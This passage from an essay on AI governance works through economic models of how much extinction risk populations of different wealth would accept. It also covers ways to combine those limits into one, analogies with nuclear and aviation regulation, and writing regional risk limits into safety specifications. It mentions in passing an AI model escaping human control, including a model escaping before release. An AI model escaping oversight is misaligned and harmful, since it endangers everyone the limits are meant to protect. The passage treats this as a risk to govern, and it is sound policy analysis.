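Poorer states have asked for different things. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call, supporting stronger oversight and warning against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, joined the Paris declaration. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned during the September meetings that hesitation could lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe".

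Pakistan asked the Security Council in November for guardrails on AI to prevent an arms race, and insisted that decisions to use nuclear weapons remain under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a better-armed neighbour, so its main worry is probably war rather than an AI model escaping human control.

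Many of these governments want more AI as well as safer AI, which gives the states that build it leverage over them. A minister who needs cheap access to American or Chinese models will hesitate to accuse either country of endangering the world. Small states are less exposed to this pressure when they act together, as Pacific island states did on climate change.

The forum with the widest membership is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN launched in September 2025. Governments and others are to meet every year, beginning in Geneva in 2026, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The agenda includes safe development and poor countries' lack of AI capacity. Every country can speak, but the meeting can't bind anyone.

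The G20, a group of large economies, has fewer members but includes both the United States and China. Miliband said Britain would make control of AI central to the group's discussions when it leads the G20 in 2027, and would seek a single set of global safety standards. Malawi will be represented only through the African Union, and Peru isn't a member. If the two countries want those standards to include a particular risk limit, they will need to agree on a figure beforehand and find a member willing to propose it.

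## How much risk different populations would accept and how to write one limit

Before Peru and Malawi can propose a risk limit, each must estimate how much risk is worth taking for its own people. Economists do this by estimating what a population would gain from AI, converting a chance of extinction into the same units, and finding the point where the danger outweighs the gain. The risk they find worth accepting ranges from almost none to almost certain death, so nobody should take a number directly from their papers. But the method shows why a limit that suits one country can be bad for another.

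### Growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by a fraction *g* each year it runs, but also has a probability *d* of killing everyone that year. People can switch it off at any time and must decide when to do so.

How much risk a population would accept depends on how much its people value their lives. Economists value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Jones calls this ratio *v*.

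Suppose that *g* is 10% and *d* is 1%. Running the AI for one more year makes people 10% richer in every later year. It also carries a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six times what people consume in it, so the expected loss is 6% of consumption. That is a good bargain at first, but people have more to lose as they get richer. Jones starts with log utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing. On that assumption, *v* rises by 0.1 for each year of 10% growth. After 40 years it reaches 10, another year of AI costs as much as it brings, and people should switch it off. The general formula for the number of years is

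T* = 1/d − v/g

and the total risk over that time is 1 − e^(−d × T*), which comes to 33% for 40 years. Jones gets the same result. People would take a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in order to become 55 times richer.

A population that got only 7% growth from the same AI would want to stop after about 14 years, at a total risk of 13%. A population that got 6% or less would refuse to start because it would get too little in return, even though its people are no more averse to risk than the others and value their lives just as highly. Even 6% is three times the average American growth rate over the past 150 years.

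Jones admits that the 1% annual risk is made up. If the risk were 2% a year, even the population with 10% growth should never switch the AI on. An error of one percentage point in a quantity nobody can measure therefore changes how long that population should run the AI from 40 years to zero.

### Attitudes to risk

People with log utility are unusually keen on AI, because extra money never stops mattering to them. Economists use a coefficient of risk aversion, γ (gamma), to measure how quickly extra money loses its value to someone. Log utility has a γ of 1, and when γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good money can do. With *g* at 10% and *d* at 1%, Jones finds that people with a γ of 2 would run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%. People with a γ of 3 would run it for 2.4 years and accept a total risk of 2%.

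In another version of the model, people face the whole danger at once, when they switch the AI on. Even if success immediately brought infinite consumption, people with a γ of 2 would accept a risk of at most 7.1%, and those with a γ of 3 at most 2.6%. With log utility, they would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) get much stricter limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all humanity between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and AI-driven growth of 30% a year with a chance of immediate extinction. If the planner discounts future wellbeing at 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 45% under log utility, 0.28% at γ = 1.5 (the paper's text misprints this as 0.0028%) and about 1 in 87,000 at γ = 2.

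Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's in large part because they place a higher value on life. Their results fit a world in which people already consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a γ of 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Nobody pays close to that much for safety, so Jones's limits of a few per cent are easier to believe. Growiec and Prettner themselves urge caution, because few economists have applied these formulas to extinction.

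Ordinary people may accept less risk than Jones's models allow. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, a rich population exposed to the risk. Half of them would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. Someone with 40 years left who only wanted to maximise their expected lifespan would accept a risk of up to 33% for the extra 20 years alone.

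The Australians turned down a hypothetical bargain, and some might choose differently if a parent were actually dying. But they may also care about something the models leave out. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, though he notes that many people find the first much worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest this aversion evolved because a population can make up for individual deaths by having more children but can't recover from extinction.

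### Why poor and sick people might accept more

These limits could be too strict for the people they should protect. Jones points out that extra money matters more to people who have little of it, so they should be more willing to accept risk for a much higher standard of living. Under log utility, someone who consumes $5,000 a year has a *v* of about 3.9 instead of 6. If the danger is 1% a year and AI brings 6% growth, people at that level would run the AI for about 35 years and accept a total risk of 29%. Under the same conditions, Americans would accept no risk.

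It is unclear how far to trust this result. At a γ of 2, the numbers that fit Americans imply that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, yet billions of people live on less and plainly find their lives worth living. A believable *v* for Malawi would have to come from Malawians' own choices.

Poor countries have a better reason to accept risk for medical gains than for money. Extra wealth brings diminishing returns, but extra years of life can be weighed directly against the years a catastrophe would take. When Jones assumes that AI would also halve the death rate, the highest acceptable one-off risk rises from 4.9% to 29% at a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at a γ of 3.

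Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument furthest. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

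(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

That figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't mean anyone should launch at 97%. Waiting could make the launch safer, though people would die in the meantime. Suppose 1 in 40 people dies each year and safety work reduces the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 20% a year. To maximise their expected lifespan, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 11%. In a population where 1 in 30 dies each year, they should launch at about 14%. If both populations started at 50% risk, the second would launch more than a year sooner.

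Bostrom draws the same conclusion about people who are old, sick or poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore want superintelligence earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom thinks this narrows the gap in remaining years of life without closing it. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment while researchers study the finished system.

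This seriously challenges the assumption that a strict limit is good for Malawi. A mother whose child has malaria has more to gain from a medical breakthrough than a healthy Norwegian. But the 97% figure depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. At a 3% annual discount rate, which Bostrom describes as medium, it falls to 44%. Without discounting, the limit is 33% if AI adds 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360.

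The larger problem is that Malawians may not get the treatment. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others but leaves this outside the paper's scope, though it is central for exposed populations. People with 35 years left who would gain only five more should accept a risk of at most 12.5%, however long people in California live. The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient with heart disease may choose a dangerous operation for herself but not for everyone else in the ward.

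Four in five Australians in Noetel's survey would support delaying advanced AI for ten years to cut the catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe were extinction, the delay would save 360 million lives in expectation. On a simple count of people now alive, it is a mistake only if earlier AI would have saved more than about 58% of the roughly 620 million people who die in ten years. That seems very unlikely in the first decade, given how long it takes to test medicines and get them to villages.

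In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic worried that people would use the calculation to justify acceleration even though it leaves out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that it could be one part of a fuller view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for AI accelerationism and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Another exchange about the paper includes the point that governments usually take a narrower view than Bostrom does, since they care relatively little about people in other countries. That is true, and it gives people in other countries a good reason to want a written limit.

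### Three populations and one limit

Countries can disagree about how much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, but they can't each have a different limit, because either everyone would survive or everyone would die. So someone has to combine the limits they prefer into one.

The simplest case is a single gamble. With probability *p* everyone dies, and otherwise a population's consumption is multiplied by *m* for good. Under log utility, success raises wellbeing from *v* to *v* + ln *m*. The population comes out ahead if (1 − *p*)(*v* + ln *m*) is greater than *v*, so the highest risk it would accept is

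p* = ln m / (v + ln m)

A hypothetical world has three populations. The builders are 20% of its people, close to the combined share of the United States and China, and success would quadruple their consumption. Their close trading partners are 25%, and success would double their consumption. The outsiders are the remaining 55%, and their consumption would rise by only 10%. Everyone has the same *v* of 6, which isolates the effect of unequal gains.

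| | Share of people | Consumption multiplied by | Limit with log utility | Limit at γ = 2 | Limit at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders | 20% | 4 | 18.8% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| Partners | 25% | 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Outsiders | 55% | 1.1 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Greater risk aversion brings the limits closer together, mainly by lowering the builders' limit. The outsiders' limit hardly changes because their gain is too small for diminishing returns to matter much. A lower value of life doesn't easily change the order of the limits either. For the outsiders to accept as much risk as their partners do under log utility, their *v* would have to fall to about 0.8, which would make a year of life worth less than a year's consumption.

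There are several ways to turn these limits into one. The table uses log utility and converts the outsiders' expected loss into years of life, assuming they have 40 years left.

| Rule | Limit for everyone | Outsiders' loss at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| The builders choose | 18.8% | 7.0 years each |
| Highest total wellbeing | 7.7% | 2.5 years each |
| Average of the limits, weighted by population | 7.2% | 2.3 years each |
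| The median person's limit | 1.6% | None |
| Unanimity | 1.6% | None |

The first rule is closest to what happens now, but it may understate the problem, because the builders' 18.8% is what their whole population would accept and the people in charge might accept more. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and chief executives who have exceptionally little fear of existential risk and may also feel that their rivals leave them no choice. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

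Setting the limit at the weighted average of 7.2% transfers welfare from outsiders to builders, even though it looks like a fair compromise. The builders end up about 14% better off, while each outsider loses the equivalent of more than two years of life. Averaging also gives each group a reason to exaggerate. If the builders claimed that they would accept any risk at all, the average would rise to 23%.

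Exaggerating does little to move a median. In a vote, a majority would accept any risk up to the median person's limit, and the builders couldn't change that by overstating the risk they would accept. But the median protects the outsiders only because they are a majority. If the outsiders were 45% of the population and the partners 35%, the median would rise from 1.6% to 10.4%. A rule requiring two-thirds of people to agree would still protect the outsiders.

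Unanimity protects everyone in the example but brings back the veto problem. The formula gives a limit of zero for anyone who gains nothing, so a single country that expected no benefit from AI could block the project.

### What sharing the gains would do

Raising the outsiders' limit would be fairly cheap. Suppose the builders start at $40,000 a year and the outsiders at $5,000. In every 100 people, the 20 builders would together gain $2.4 million a year. Doubling the 55 outsiders' consumption, instead of raising it by 10%, would take about another $250,000 a year, roughly a tenth of the builders' gain. If the builders paid for this, the outsiders' limit would rise from 1.6% to 10.4%, while the builders' would fall from 18.8% to 17.9%.

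The outsiders would have to believe the promise. If they thought there was an even chance that the builders would break it, their limit would be 6.2%. They have some reason to doubt it, given how long Africans waited for affordable HIV drugs.

Medicine would do more than money for people in this position. Two extra years of life on top of the original 10% gain would raise the outsiders' limit to about 6%, and four extra years would raise it as much as doubling their consumption would. A binding promise to supply new medicines at cost might therefore be the most useful thing a building state could offer.

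But a higher risk limit reduces how much outsiders benefit, and at 10.4%, those whose consumption doubles are no better off than if nobody had built the AI. If the world kept the limit at 1.6% and still shared the gains, each of them would gain the equivalent of nearly four years of life. So exposed states should be wary of any deal that offers them a share of the gains in return for accepting more danger, and should ask for both shared gains and a low limit.

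### How regulators and rights theorists set limits

Break-even calculations give the highest risk a population could accept without being worse off. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation require much lower risks than that.

*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that a site's total risk of an accident that kills 100 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 100,000 a year. Inspectors stop pressing for improvements only when the risk is below 1 in 10 million a year, but the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable at any level. For an individual member of the public, the regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable.

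These rules are far stricter than break-even. Suppose a power station made everyone in Britain permanently 0.1% richer. The formula for a single gamble would then allow a 1 in 6,000 chance of killing them all, or more than 11,000 expected deaths. The regulator's upper level for an accident that kills 100 people allows about 0.06 expected deaths over 60 years. Scaling that level up to eight billion people, as Kent did for particle colliders, gives an extinction limit of about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

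Aviation safety rules start from the risk that is tolerable for the whole industry. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, treats a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Designers must show that such a failure is not expected in the entire working life of all aeroplanes of that type. No single fault may cause one, however improbable. Engineers must also use calculated probabilities to supplement their judgement, not replace it, which is sensible advice for AI safety too.

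Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists behind the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, wants AI developers to meet the same kind of standard. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports his comparison: people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown, and the limit for extinction by AI could be one in 100 million. Some chief executives put the actual risk at about one in ten, which is ten million times that limit. Even if the limit were a thousand times looser, their estimate would still exceed it by a factor of ten thousand.

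Defenders of AI can reply that a power station competes with other power stations, while nothing else offers what superintelligence might. This justifies a looser limit than aviation's for benefits that people can't get more safely, but not for a risk that more testing could remove. It gives the outsiders little reason to accept a looser limit, because their gain is only 10%.

Rights theorists also object to break-even limits because someone with a right not to face a danger doesn't have to waive that right as soon as they are offered a deal that would leave them slightly better off. Neither Hansson's account of fair exchange nor the domination account gives a numerical limit, but both count against the weighted average, because it makes most people worse off for the sake of a minority.

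The nuclear regulator's limit for individuals shows how to combine rights with trade-offs. Nobody should face more than a set risk, however much others would gain, and below that level regulators weigh the cost of further precautions. But this limit alone would be too weak for extinction, because it would allow a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone on Earth dies, which adds up to about 1% over a century. An AI limit would also need a much lower ceiling on the risk of events that kill very large numbers of people together.

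### One limit for all developers

Scott Aaronson calls the chance of extinction a person would accept from AI a *Faust parameter*, and Aaronson's own is 2%. Häggström doesn't give a personal figure, but places it far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the current risk, which Häggström judges to be well into double-digit percentages. The lower bound reflects that even crossing a street probably has a greater than 1 in 10³⁰ chance of setting off a global catastrophe.

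The limit has to apply to the combined risk from all developers, whatever figure is chosen. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Several companies releasing a few models a year could reach that number quickly, and each could truthfully report that none of its releases had exceeded 2%.

Aircraft engineers avoid this by starting with the total risk. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes an overall target of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in every 10 million flying hours. If a large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per hour. Likewise, a total limit of 1.6% across 35 AI releases would allow each release a risk of about 1 in 2,200.

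The hard part is dividing the permitted risk among developers. An auction would favour the richest companies, and equal shares would encourage companies to set up subsidiaries to claim more. Nobody knows how many models companies will release, so it would be safer to set a total for each year and let developers apply for part of it. Risk from developers outside the agreement must count toward the same total. If they already impose 1%, developers inside the agreement have only about 0.6% left.

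Releases may not be independent, either. If every model shares the same hidden flaw, surviving the first ten releases is some evidence that the eleventh is safe, and simple multiplication overstates the danger. But that evidence is very weak if each new model is much more capable than the last. A specification also has to cover training and internal use, since a model can escape even if the company never releases it.

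### Separate limits for each region

A limit on extinction risk alone is not enough, because a system could meet it and still carry a high risk of a disaster in South Asia. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. A specification should also set these levels separately for each place.

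Suppose it counted only events that killed at least 1% of the world's people, or 80 million. Every person in Malawi could die without reaching that threshold. A regional rule, using the notation for guaranteed safe AI, would look like this:

P_w(more than 1% of the people in region r die) ≤ ε_r, for every region r and every w in W

Each region *r* has its own limit, ε_r, and the guarantee must hold under every description of the world in the set *W*. The threshold is a share of the region's own people, so small and poor regions count as much as large and rich ones. There should also be a worldwide limit, because if twenty regions each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a separate disaster, the chance that at least one region suffered one would be about 2%.

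The rule works only if the world model includes how people live and die in each region. For example, a pathogen could infect 30% of people and kill 1% of those infected where hospitals have enough oxygen, but 3% where they don't. A model based on rich countries would predict that 0.3% of a region's people would die, well under the limit. In a country without enough hospital oxygen, 0.9% would die. A slightly more infectious pathogen would exceed the limit there, while the model would still predict deaths well below it.

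Many poor countries keep incomplete death records, so modellers will often be unsure which figure is right. They should then include the whole plausible range in *W*. Because the guarantee has to hold for the worst description in *W*, uncertainty about Malawi makes the proof harder. That gives developers a reason to pay for better data from Malawi and to involve people who know its clinics, ports and food markets. If modellers instead fill the gaps with an average from elsewhere, missing data makes the proof easier.

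The verifier, which checks the proof, can't correct a world model that leaves these things out, and it can't choose the limit. In the three-population example, the same formula and the same value of life give a limit of 18.8% for the builders and 1.6% for the outsiders. Whoever writes the specification decides which limit it contains. The verifier could confirm that a system stays below either one with equal rigor, but developers would find the builders' limit much easier to meet.
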